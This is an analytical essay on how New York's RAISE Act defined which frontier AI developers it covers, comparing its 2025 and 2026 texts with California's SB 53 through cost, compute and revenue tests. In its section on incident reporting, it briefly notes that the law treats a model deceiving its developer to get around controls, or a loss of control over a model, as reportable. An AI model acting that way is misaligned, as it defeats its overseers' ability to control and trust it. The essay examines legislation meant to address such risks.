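If the developer in the earlier example had privately negotiated the $1.10 price for its run of 80 million chip-hours, it could have argued under the March 2025 text that its compute cost was $88 million. The June 2025 text pointed to $120 million, the cost at the published price.

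Zvi called the bill's method for calculating costs "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was generous in letting developers do the calculation themselves, but it was less clear than he suggested, because published prices for the same chip varied by company and contract length, and the bill didn't say which prices to include in the average or how to weight them.

### First-time developers, cost reports and the link to New York

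Lawmakers removed the clause on first-time developers in two steps. The Senate's A print still required a safety plan before training, but the company no longer had to publish it, only to send a redacted copy to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The B print dropped the clause.

Under the June 2025 text, a company training its first frontier model had no duties until training finished. The March 2025 text would have required written protections against theft of the model's weights from the first day of training, but the June text required them only before the company put the finished model to use. The B print also removed "creation" from the definition of critical harm, leaving only harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model.

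The old clause would have worked badly with the new cost rule. A company can't be sure a run is the final one until it sees the result, so it would have had to predict before training which runs would count.

Ending the yearly cost reports and their outside audits did not change which companies were large developers, but it left the state with less information about what those companies spent. Each developer still had to assess its own costs but no longer had to show anyone the result. Casper and colleagues instead recommend itemized reports in which developers justify each estimate and exclusion, which they compare to the financial records that companies already file with regulators.

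The B print also deleted a clause requiring courts to hold related companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. The broad definition of "person" stayed, so splitting a training budget among subsidiaries was still risky.

The Senate's A print added a limit that was not in the March 2025 text, restricting the bill to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. This changed little for most companies, since a model that anyone can use online is available in New York. MultiState expected the word "operating" to "create a de facto national standard".

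The limit would matter for a model that a company used only internally. Suppose a company in Texas trains a $150 million model and uses it only in its Texas offices. The March 2025 text covered that model on its face, because "deploy" included a developer's own use, but the June 2025 text didn't cover it. Bores had told The Cognitive Revolution in May that having any employees or business presence in New York would be enough for the bill to apply, but the clause refers to the model's location, not the company's. A sales office in Manhattan wouldn't bring the Texas model under the bill unless someone there used or worked on it.

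The clause left unclear whether spending on a model with no link to New York counted toward the $100 million total. If the same company released a $10 million distilled version in New York, it would be a large developer only if the $150 million spent on the Texas model counted. The bill applied "only" to models with a link to New York, which could mean that this spending didn't count, but the definition of a large developer had no geographic limit.

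Finally, the A print removed an exception for federal contracts. The March version had exempted a product or service from the bill's main duties to the extent that those duties strictly conflicted with a large developer's contract with a federal agency. Without that exception, a developer could rely only on whatever protection federal law already gave it.

Only the change to published prices could have turned a company that was outside the March bill into a large developer. The other changes either left the group of covered companies as it was or made it smaller:

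| Change | First Senate print | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million minimum for distilled models | B, June 9 | Narrower |
| $5 million condition removed from the developer definition | B, June 9 | Neutral, because of the new minimum |
| Only the final training run counts | B, June 9 | Narrower |
| Published cloud prices | A, June 3 | Slightly wider, where private prices are lower |
| No safety plan before a first frontier model | B, June 9 | Narrower during training |
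| No yearly cost report | A, June 3 | Neutral, but harder to check |
| Link to New York | A, June 3 | Narrower, mainly for models used privately elsewhere |
| No exception for federal contracts | A, June 3 | Wider for some products, but not for companies |

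## June to December 2025: the dispute over coverage and the governor's signature

The RAISE Act, as passed on June 12, defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on the final training runs of such models. Over the next six months, supporters and opponents told Governor Hochul very different things about which companies the definition covered.

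### What supporters claimed

Gounardes's announcement that day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), described the bill as applying only to "the largest AI companies that have spent over $100 million" on computing to train advanced models. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, wrote that small startups were "completely exempt".

The $100 million part was right, except for the rare firm that bought full rights to someone else's frontier model. "Largest" was less accurate, because a lab with 30 employees and no customers would have been covered if it had spent $150 million on a final run of more than 10^26 operations. A company with 100,000 employees would have had no duties if its most expensive run had cost $90 million.

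Supporters also made the bill sound broader than it was. Encode described it as applying to companies "spending more than $100M on computers for AI development". In the version the legislature passed, spending on experiments and failed runs didn't count toward that amount, and neither did spending on models too small or too cheap to be frontier models. A company could have spent several hundred million dollars on computers for AI development without being covered.

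### What industry groups and investors claimed

Opponents made a similar mistake but drew the opposite conclusion. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran a campaign page asking New Yorkers to demand a veto. The page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, warned that the $100 million was counted "over the entire life of a company" and included all its research, "so every startup will eventually be covered".

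The bill had no time limit, so money spent on a frontier model in 2026 would still have counted in 2036. The rest of the claim was wrong because the bill counted only spending on frontier models. A startup that spent $10 million a year training small, non-frontier models would pass $100 million in its eleventh year, but its total under the bill would still be zero.

The group also predicted that more organizations would reach $100 million as training became more efficient, but the fixed $100 million test would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. The group was right that the bill counted distilled models costing "just $5 million" as frontier models, but a company that made one had no duties until its total training costs passed $100 million.

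About thirty investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Ron Conway of SV Angel, had written to the legislature's leaders two weeks before the bill passed. In their letter, printed in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), they argued that safety plans and yearly outside audits would favor "established, large corporations over nimble, growing startups". They didn't mention the $100 million test, but the audits would have applied only to large developers. The New York State Senate's A print of June 3 still included the audits. The B print dropped them, so the bill that reached Hochul no longer contained the requirement the investors mainly objected to.

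The investors' other complaint, about open-source AI, is stronger. They feared that individuals and small teams would face legal risks for releasing models. The June 2025 text wouldn't have created those risks, because it placed no duties on someone who downloaded a published model and adapted it. However, a large developer had to test whether other people could modify its model in dangerous ways, and couldn't release the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. If a company like Meta had kept a model private for that reason, small teams that build on free models couldn't have used it. Encode correctly replied that the bill's security rules covered only models within a developer's control, but this didn't address the release ban.

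Six days after the vote, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) warned that several newly passed bills, including the RAISE Act, would burden "startups and smaller companies" and keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting AI. The second claim was wrong about the RAISE Act, which placed no duties on a hospital or advertising agency that used someone else's model. The act could have affected such a hospital only if it had led a developer to withhold a model.

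The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, according to Transformer's June 2025 article *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. But a startup would have gained very little by leaving New York. The bill gave startups below the $100 million threshold no duties, and those above it would still have had duties for any model they offered to New Yorkers, wherever their offices were.

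Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a narrower worry, according to Transformer. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies", which could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. But the bill told courts to set penalties by the severity of the violation, so a late form shouldn't have led to a $10 million fine. Nearly every "smaller" company that could be fined had also already spent more than $100 million on training, so it wasn't a small business, even if it was small compared with Google.

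Some objections to the bill can't be tested against its text. Investors fund a startup partly for what it might become, so the prospect of New York's rules could have made a startup that hoped to train a $150 million model in five years slightly less attractive to them, though nobody measured this effect.

The campaign against the RAISE Act was well funded for a state bill. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York during 2025, most of it through lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The group had also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill, and the ads appeared more than 6 million times. Bores complained that venture capital groups had passed up the chance to comment on his drafts and were now paying to kill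 the bill. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it.

### How California's law changed the argument

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law puts some duties on every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and reserves the heavier ones for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's bill used a spending test rather than a revenue test, so a company could now face different tests in the two states.

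In October, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared the two in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025). Gluck pointed out that both started from the same number of operations and that neither was meant for small developers, but that California's revenue test "could bring a distinct group of companies into scope". Gluck's summary of New York's coverage rules matches the June 2025 text, although the definition of critical harm beside it comes from an earlier print of the bill.

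Four invented companies show the difference. Each has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations and offers it in both states.

| Cost of final training run | Revenue last year | New York, June 2025 text | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $1 billion | All duties | All duties |
| $150 million | $20 million | All duties | Lighter duties only |
| $80 million | $1 billion | No duties | All duties |
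| $80 million | $20 million | No duties | Lighter duties only |

Supporters of the RAISE Act focused on companies like the one in the second row, which have rich investors and few customers. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which had no revenue but was thought to be training large models. It was not public whether any of those models had passed 10^26 operations or $100 million, so although the company fits the type, New York's test may not have covered it.

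The bottom two rows, which got less attention, show companies that California's law covered and New York's bill did not. Gluck thought SB 53 might cover more companies overall, partly because of its lighter tier. New York's bill had no such tier, so a developer had either all of the bill's duties or none.

SB 53 also let Hochul ask for a text that another Democratic governor had already signed, rather than sign or veto the bill. Industry groups that had wanted a veto could now ask her to match California's law, a request that was easier to defend. A Tech:NYC representative told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like the California law, according to The American Prospect.

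The coverage test became more important to supporters because the biggest AI companies already had to comply with SB 53. A New York copy of that law would change little for those companies, except that a second state could punish violations. New York could go further by imposing full duties on well-funded companies with little revenue and by banning unreasonably risky releases.

### The December rewrite

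The bill reached Hochul on December 9, and she sent the legislature a marked-up version the same day. The accounts of that draft are press reports, based mostly on unnamed people who had read it.

The first report was by the journalist Issie Lapowsky, in the online publication Transformer. Two sources told Lapowsky (2025) that Hochul had replaced the whole bill with California's wording. The $500 million revenue test replaced the $100 million spending test, and the clause on distilled models was gone. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also relied on sources who had reviewed the document, and described the new text as nearly identical to California's. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) is stronger evidence for the general outline, because the outlet viewed the proposal itself and found that it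 closely followed SB 53. The best confirmation of Lapowsky's account of the coverage terms is the New York State Senate's amending bill of January 2026, which used the same $500 million threshold.

Axios reported that the rewrite dropped requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign companies like DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources was less careful, complaining about the missing distillation clause, "They just let China off the hook." This overstates the clause's effect, since a company making only distilled models at DeepSeek's reported price would have needed well over a dozen of them to become a large developer.

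Removing the spending test probably mattered more for Chinese companies than removing the distillation clause. A Chinese lab that spent $150 million training its own model and offered it in New York would have been a large developer under the June 2025 text, regardless of its revenue. The revenue test would exempt that lab from the heavier duties if it earned less than $500 million. The test wouldn't exempt every Chinese developer, though, because it includes affiliates' revenue, and some labs belong to very large internet companies.

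Lapowsky's sources saw little room to negotiate. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one said. Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). On December 12, a group of New York parents, some of whom blamed AI chatbots or social media for their children's deaths, asked her to sign the bill as passed in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Four days later she was still pressing lawmakers to scale it back, three people familiar with the talks told WSHU (2025), a public radio station.

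Why Hochul went so far is less clear. That week Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. The American Prospect noted that Conway and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for the governor. But Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000, and Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also thought Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. The timing and the donations are consistent with industry influence but do not prove it.

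According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15-day deadline. They also won a requirement that safety plans explain in detail how a developer handles risks, and a new state office to oversee the law. They failed to restore the release ban or the spending test.

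City & State doesn't explain why the deadline came back and the spending test didn't. One plausible reason is that a stricter deadline is easy to combine with California's law, because a company that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day limit. A different coverage test would have imposed full duties on companies that California had chosen to exempt from them, which is harder to present as alignment with California's law.

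How much the sponsors lost on coverage depends on the company. MultiState concluded that both versions covered the most advanced developers. That is fair for companies like OpenAI and Google, but it leaves out the well-funded newcomers that were covered under one test and not the other. Bores still counted the deal as a win because it went beyond SB 53 in other ways, and he called California's law "merely a first step".

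### The text signed and the text agreed

Hochul signed the bill on December 19 and explained her decision in an approval memorandum. Her main criticism was that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She then announced an agreement with the legislature on "certain clarifications". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reproduces the list of clarifications, which included published safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and the new office.

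In the passages that the two law firms quoted, Hochul didn't mention training costs, revenue or distilled models. She called the changes "clarifications", though they replaced the test that decided who was covered. The only hint of this was that she wrote about incident reports filed by a "frontier developer", a term used in California's law but not in the bill on her desk.

The sponsors' announcement was no clearer. In it, the New York State Senate listed what New York had gained over California, including fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and left out the loss of the spending test. It described the new office and the lower fines as parts of the law signed that day, but neither was in the signed text. That text was still the B print from June:

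| | Text signed on December 19 | Text agreed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent training frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

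Some early reports confused the signed text with the agreed revisions. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that the law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which was the test in the agreed revisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine combined the signed $100 million test with the agreed fines, and included a yearly outside audit that lawmakers had removed in June. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, correctly stated that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted law.

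The difference was large for some companies. For example, a startup with no revenue might have planned to finish a $150 million model in February 2026 and release it in New York that April. Under the signed text, it would have to publish a safety plan before the release or face a fine of up to $10 million. Under the agreed text, it would have only the lighter duties, starting in 2027. The agreed definitions didn't appear in a bill until January 6, and even then the signed text remained the law.

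The startup could reasonably have relied on the agreed text. Hochul had negotiated changes to roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, according to MultiState, and no legislature had gone back on such a deal. But if lawmakers had missed the deadline or changed their minds, the $100 million test would have stayed in force, and the startup would have been a large developer without a safety plan.

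## January to March 2026: California's definitions replace the cost tests

The amendments agreed in December became law, but only after the old text was due to take effect. Bores and Gounardes introduced the amending bill in early January 2026, as A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed S8828 on January 28. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 on February 25 and passed it on March 11. The bill went to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) gives the same dates.

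Some summaries, including a later version of Gluck's comparison with California, cite the Act as A9449. Only S8828 became law, but A9449 has the same wording. Neither chamber amended S8828, so the January print is the final text.

The section of the new bill that moved the Act's start date to January 1, 2027 took effect as soon as Hochul signed the bill. The sections that replace the old definitions take effect on that January date. The drafters seem to have assumed that the old text wouldn't have taken effect yet. They evidently wanted no developer to have duties under either text for the rest of 2026, but the bill doesn't address the eight days in March when the June 2025 text was nominally in force.

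### From foundation model to large frontier developer

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the State Assembly's matching print of the same title use definitions that build on one another, from a kind of model to a kind of company.

The 2026 text defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The 2025 texts didn't require a model to meet these conditions. A company that trained a model only on protein sequences, and only to design proteins, would be outside the 2026 text even if training used 5 × 10^26 operations. The Act doesn't define "broad", so it would be harder to argue that a more versatile model of this kind is excluded.

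A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the cost of that computation. The hypothetical company with ten $95 million models had no duties under the 2025 texts. Under the new definition, all ten would be frontier models if they were general-purpose.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. Lawmakers had deleted the duties of first-time developers in June 2025, and this wording restores coverage during training. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. If it had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25, it would become one when it decided to continue past 10^26.

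A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandons it after a week presumably stops being a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computation and no longer intends to. If it finishes the run, it remains a frontier developer indefinitely, because the definition has no time limit.

An affiliate is a person that controls another person, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. An investor with a small stake and no control is not an affiliate. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definition, which is the same.

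A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### What the amendment removed

The amendment deleted the definition of compute cost and every dollar figure that depended on it: the $100 million minimum for an ordinary frontier model, the $5 million minimum for a distilled one, and the $100 million total that made a company a large developer. Developers no longer have to average cloud prices or decide which training run was the final one. A model also no longer falls outside the law because computing gets cheaper, since the threshold of 10^26 operations does not depend on price.

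The 2026 text also dropped the clause on distilled models and the rule on ownership transfers. Under the 2025 texts, a company that bought full rights to a frontier model became the large developer responsible for it. Under the 2026 text, a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer, so it could release the model it bought without publishing a report. The seller would still be a frontier developer, but it wouldn't be releasing the model.

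The drafters considered sales, since they required a large frontier developer to renew its registration when ownership of a frontier model changes, but they gave the buyer no duties. A genuine sale would probably avoid the act's duties, but a sham sale to a friendly company might not, because "person" still includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

### Adding up a model's training

The June 2025 text left it unclear whether pretraining and reinforcement learning were part of the same training run. The 2026 text counts the operations in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

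If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Cooley points out that later training can put a model over the threshold even if pretraining didn't. A model can also cross the threshold over several versions. For example, a developer might release a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, then train it further with 2 × 10^25 for a second version and another 2 × 10^25 for a third. Only the third version, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model.

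Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers for grading. The Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include generating those answers as well as adjusting the model's weights.

Failed runs and small experiments probably don't count, because the finished model isn't a modified version of any of them. Operations used for separate versions of one model shouldn't be added together either, because the definition applies to one model at a time. For example, a developer might train a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and make ten specialized versions of it, using 2 × 10^24 operations for each. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but each version has had only 9.2 × 10^25.

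### Fine-tuning another company's model

A startup might download a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^23 operations of its own. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. Whether the startup is a frontier developer depends on whether the other company's operations count as the startup's own.

The better reading is that the startup does not inherit the computing power used earlier to train the model. A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the line, and the startup has used one-thousandth of that amount. If developers inherited earlier operations, this condition would be redundant, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet it, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect.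 Inheritance would also make any hobbyist who adjusted a large downloaded model a frontier developer.

However, the condition refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those include the rule that adds the original run to later training. A regulator could therefore claim that the same total applies to both definitions. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the Act covers them.

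California's SB 1047 avoided the problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuned models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*). Neither SB 53 nor New York's 2026 text has such a threshold.

The two readings give different results for companies that start from someone else's model and add fewer than 10^26 operations:

| Work on the model | Model's total | Frontier developer, if only its own operations count? | If it inherits earlier operations? |
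|---|---|---|---|
| Startup adds 10^23 to another company's 3 × 10^26 model | Just over 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Company adds 6 × 10^25 to another company's 6 × 10^25 model | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Company adds 1.2 × 10^26 to another company's 3 × 10^26 model | 4.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Company adds 3 × 10^25 to its own 8 × 10^25 model | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The better reading leaves a gap, as the second row shows. The finished model is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report on it. The two companies would count as one person if they were acting in concert, but not if one had only downloaded the other's published model.

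### Distilled models without a distillation clause

A distilled model usually has its own weights and isn't a modified copy of its teacher. Its "original training run" is therefore its own, and the operations used to train the teacher almost certainly don't count. A model distilled with 10^24 operations from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 is well below the threshold, however closely it matches the teacher's abilities. Lawmakers repealed the one clause that had covered such models, which supports this reading.

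It is less clear whether the operations the teacher uses to write its answers count toward the small model's total. If a developer generates a million answers, stores them and trains the small model later, generating them looks like preparing data. If the teacher grades the small model's answers during reinforcement learning, the grading is arguably part of "computing for" reinforcement learning. The Act doesn't distinguish between the two, but the difference would matter only for a small model that was already close to 10^26 operations.

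A developer can also make a small model by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining what is left. The operations used to train the large model may count here, because the developer is modifying "a preceding foundation model" instead of starting a new one. Two equally capable small models could then have different legal status because their developers used different methods.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the Act and can adopt rules to implement it. The office could explain how to count operations in cases like these, but it could hardly restore the distillation clause, which the legislature chose to repeal.

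### Revenue from last year and from affiliates

The $500 million test covers all gross revenue, not just revenue from AI or from New York customers. Profits and investment don't affect the test, so a startup that raises $2 billion from investors but sells nothing is below the threshold.

The test also uses the previous year's figures, which delays the heavier duties for a fast-growing company. Suppose an independent lab that has trained a frontier model earns $80 million in 2026, $900 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028:

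| Year | Revenue that counts | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $80 million, from 2026 | No |
| 2028 | $900 million, from 2027 | Yes |
| 2029 | $400 million, from 2028 | No |

The lab might pass $500 million in revenue in the spring of 2027 and release its most capable model that summer, but it wouldn't need a safety framework until January 2028. It would then have the heavier duties throughout 2028, even though its revenue was below $500 million. A company with revenue close to $500 million may also not know its status on January 1, because it won't have finished its accounts for the previous year.

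The affiliate rule can remove this delay. If a company with $10 billion in revenue last year buys a small lab in June, the lab and its new affiliate "collectively had" more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so the lab seems to become a large frontier developer on the day of the purchase. The rule also keeps a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

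The Act doesn't specify whether "collectively" includes sales between affiliates, and it could be read either way. Suppose a lab earns $300 million, all of it from its parent company, and the parent earns $250 million from outside customers. Their separate revenues add up to $550 million, which is above the threshold. Combined accounts normally leave out sales within a group, so they would show $250 million, which is below it.

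### Two tiers of duties

The 2026 text replaces the single set of duties in the June 2025 text with two tiers:

| Duty | Frontier developers below the revenue line | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
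| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in model reports | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register with the state and pay part of the office's costs | No | Yes |

The basic report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page. A developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to disclose whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

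The written requirements for incident reporting are more demanding, but few events would trigger them. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts even if nobody has been hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

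Large frontier developers must explain in their framework how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. To register, they file a disclosure statement that includes the company's major owners and renew it at least every two years.

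A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so it may have to register before the model exists. For example, a technology company with $3 billion in revenue would have to register by the time it began training its first frontier model in Albany.

### Penalties and the lower tier

The main penalty clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. It doesn't mention other frontier developers.

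A developer with $200 million in revenue that never publishes a report, or conceals a critical safety incident, therefore violates the Act but doesn't face a fine under this clause. Private citizens can't sue it under the Act either. Gluck lists injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) among the attorney general's remedies, but the penalty clause in the bill Hochul signed provides only for fines.

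A second, smaller penalty of $1,000 a day applies to anyone who develops or operates a "large frontier model" without a current registration. The Act doesn't define that term, but it probably means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, since only those companies have to register. If so, this penalty doesn't help enforce the lower tier.

Other laws may fill part of the gap. The Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company that lied to customers about its model's safety could still face a case for fraud or deceptive practices. New York's Executive Law also lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly acts illegally, and that power might extend to a developer that kept ignoring the Act. A company may also comply because its customers or investors insist. Still, a state that wanted smaller developers to take these duties seriously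 would normally penalize violations.

California also limits its fines to large frontier developers, but SB 53 bars every frontier developer, including those in the lower tier, from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's 2026 text has no whistleblower section.

### How California arrived at $500 million

New York took its definitions from a law that had itself started with a spending test. SB 53 changed its coverage threshold several times in 2025:

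| Version of SB 53 | Who had duties |
|---|---|
| March 27 | Anyone who had trained a foundation model with computation costing at least $100 million |
| July 8 | Anyone who had trained, or begun training, a foundation model above 10^26 operations |
| Amendments agreed at the July 16 hearing | The same developers, but only those with annual revenue above $100 million |
| September 5 | All frontier developers, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million |

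The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) described the first of these definitions as narrow. At that stage, the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but it didn't require safety frameworks. The July 8 version added that requirement and dropped the spending test. Its findings stated that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", which would have made a separate test of resources unnecessary.

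The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on July 16, wasn't satisfied with that. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), cited an expert group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group had concluded that a computation threshold might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. To spare smaller startups, the bill's author agreed to add the $100 million revenue test. Anthropic had used the same figure that month in its own transparency proposal.

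By September the figure was $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". That explains why the figure rose, but not why it rose to $500 million.

The September changes, which the committee presented as narrowing the bill, reduced duties for some developers and added them for others. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue went from full duties to lighter ones. One with $20 million, which would have had no duties under the July amendments, now had to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

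The September version also limited the reporting requirement to models above 10^26 operations. The July version would have required a large developer to publish a report for every new foundation model it released, including small ones. New York copied the September version, so a large frontier developer can release a distilled model below that threshold without publishing a report on it.

The higher revenue threshold didn't satisfy every opponent. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can also build dangerous models. They quoted Newsom's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company. They overstated their case by saying the bill covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, when its lower tier also covers smaller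 developers. But those developers need no safety framework and face no fines, so the groups' main argument is still valid, and it applies equally to New York.

The expert group also warned that company-size tests can cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This is less of a problem in either state, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue isn't covered unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is well beyond experimenting.

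### Where New York's scope still differs

The coverage definitions in the two laws are nearly identical, but New York's 2026 text keeps the June 2025 rule that a model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside California, so the practical difference may be small.

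The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "deploy" to making a model available to a third party. A company that uses a frontier model only within its own New York office isn't deploying it, so it doesn't have to provide a model report. It still has to report incidents, because the model is "operating" in the state.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change who counts as a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. New York's new office must include any recommended changes to the Act in a yearly report starting in 2028. Neither agency can change the thresholds without its state's legislature.

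Unlike California, New York also exempts some research institutions. The 2025 texts excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, wherever they were, but the 2026 exemption covers only those "in New York State". A Massachusetts university that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and offered it to New Yorkers would therefore be a frontier developer, even if its research were the same as that of an exempt university in Ithaca. If the Massachusetts university and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue, it would also have the heavier duties.

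The amendment exempts the Empire AI consortium by name. Opponents of the 2025 bill had complained that its university exemption would protect Empire AI. The new exemption is broader, covering the consortium whatever it trains, while universities are exempt only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

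## Which developers each version would cover

A developer's computation, costs and revenue together determine whether it gained or lost duties when the 2026 text replaced the spending test. The table applies all three texts to eight invented cases.

This comparison assumes that each model is general-purpose, that people in New York can use it, and that no abandoned training runs added to its cost. The distilled models have abilities similar to those of a larger model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

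| Developer or model | March 2025 text | June 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with $5 billion in revenue and a $500 million run | All duties | All duties | Heavier duties |
| Well-funded lab with $10 million in revenue and a $150 million run above 10^26 operations | All duties | All duties | Lighter duties only |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue and a $60 million run above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties | Heavier duties |
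| Company with $10 million in revenue and a $60 million run above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties | Lighter duties only |
| The same small company, owned by a parent with $5 billion in revenue | No duties | No duties | Heavier duties |
| Company that only distills others' models, with 20 models at $5.1 million each | All duties | All duties | No duties |
| Large lab's own distilled model, costing $20 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
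| Capable model trained below 10^26 operations, without distillation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The lab in the first row passes every test easily. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. If this is the lab's first frontier model, the versions differ mainly in when the lab's duties begin. The March 2025 text required a safety plan before training, the June 2025 text required nothing until the model was finished, and the 2026 text covers the lab from the first day of training.

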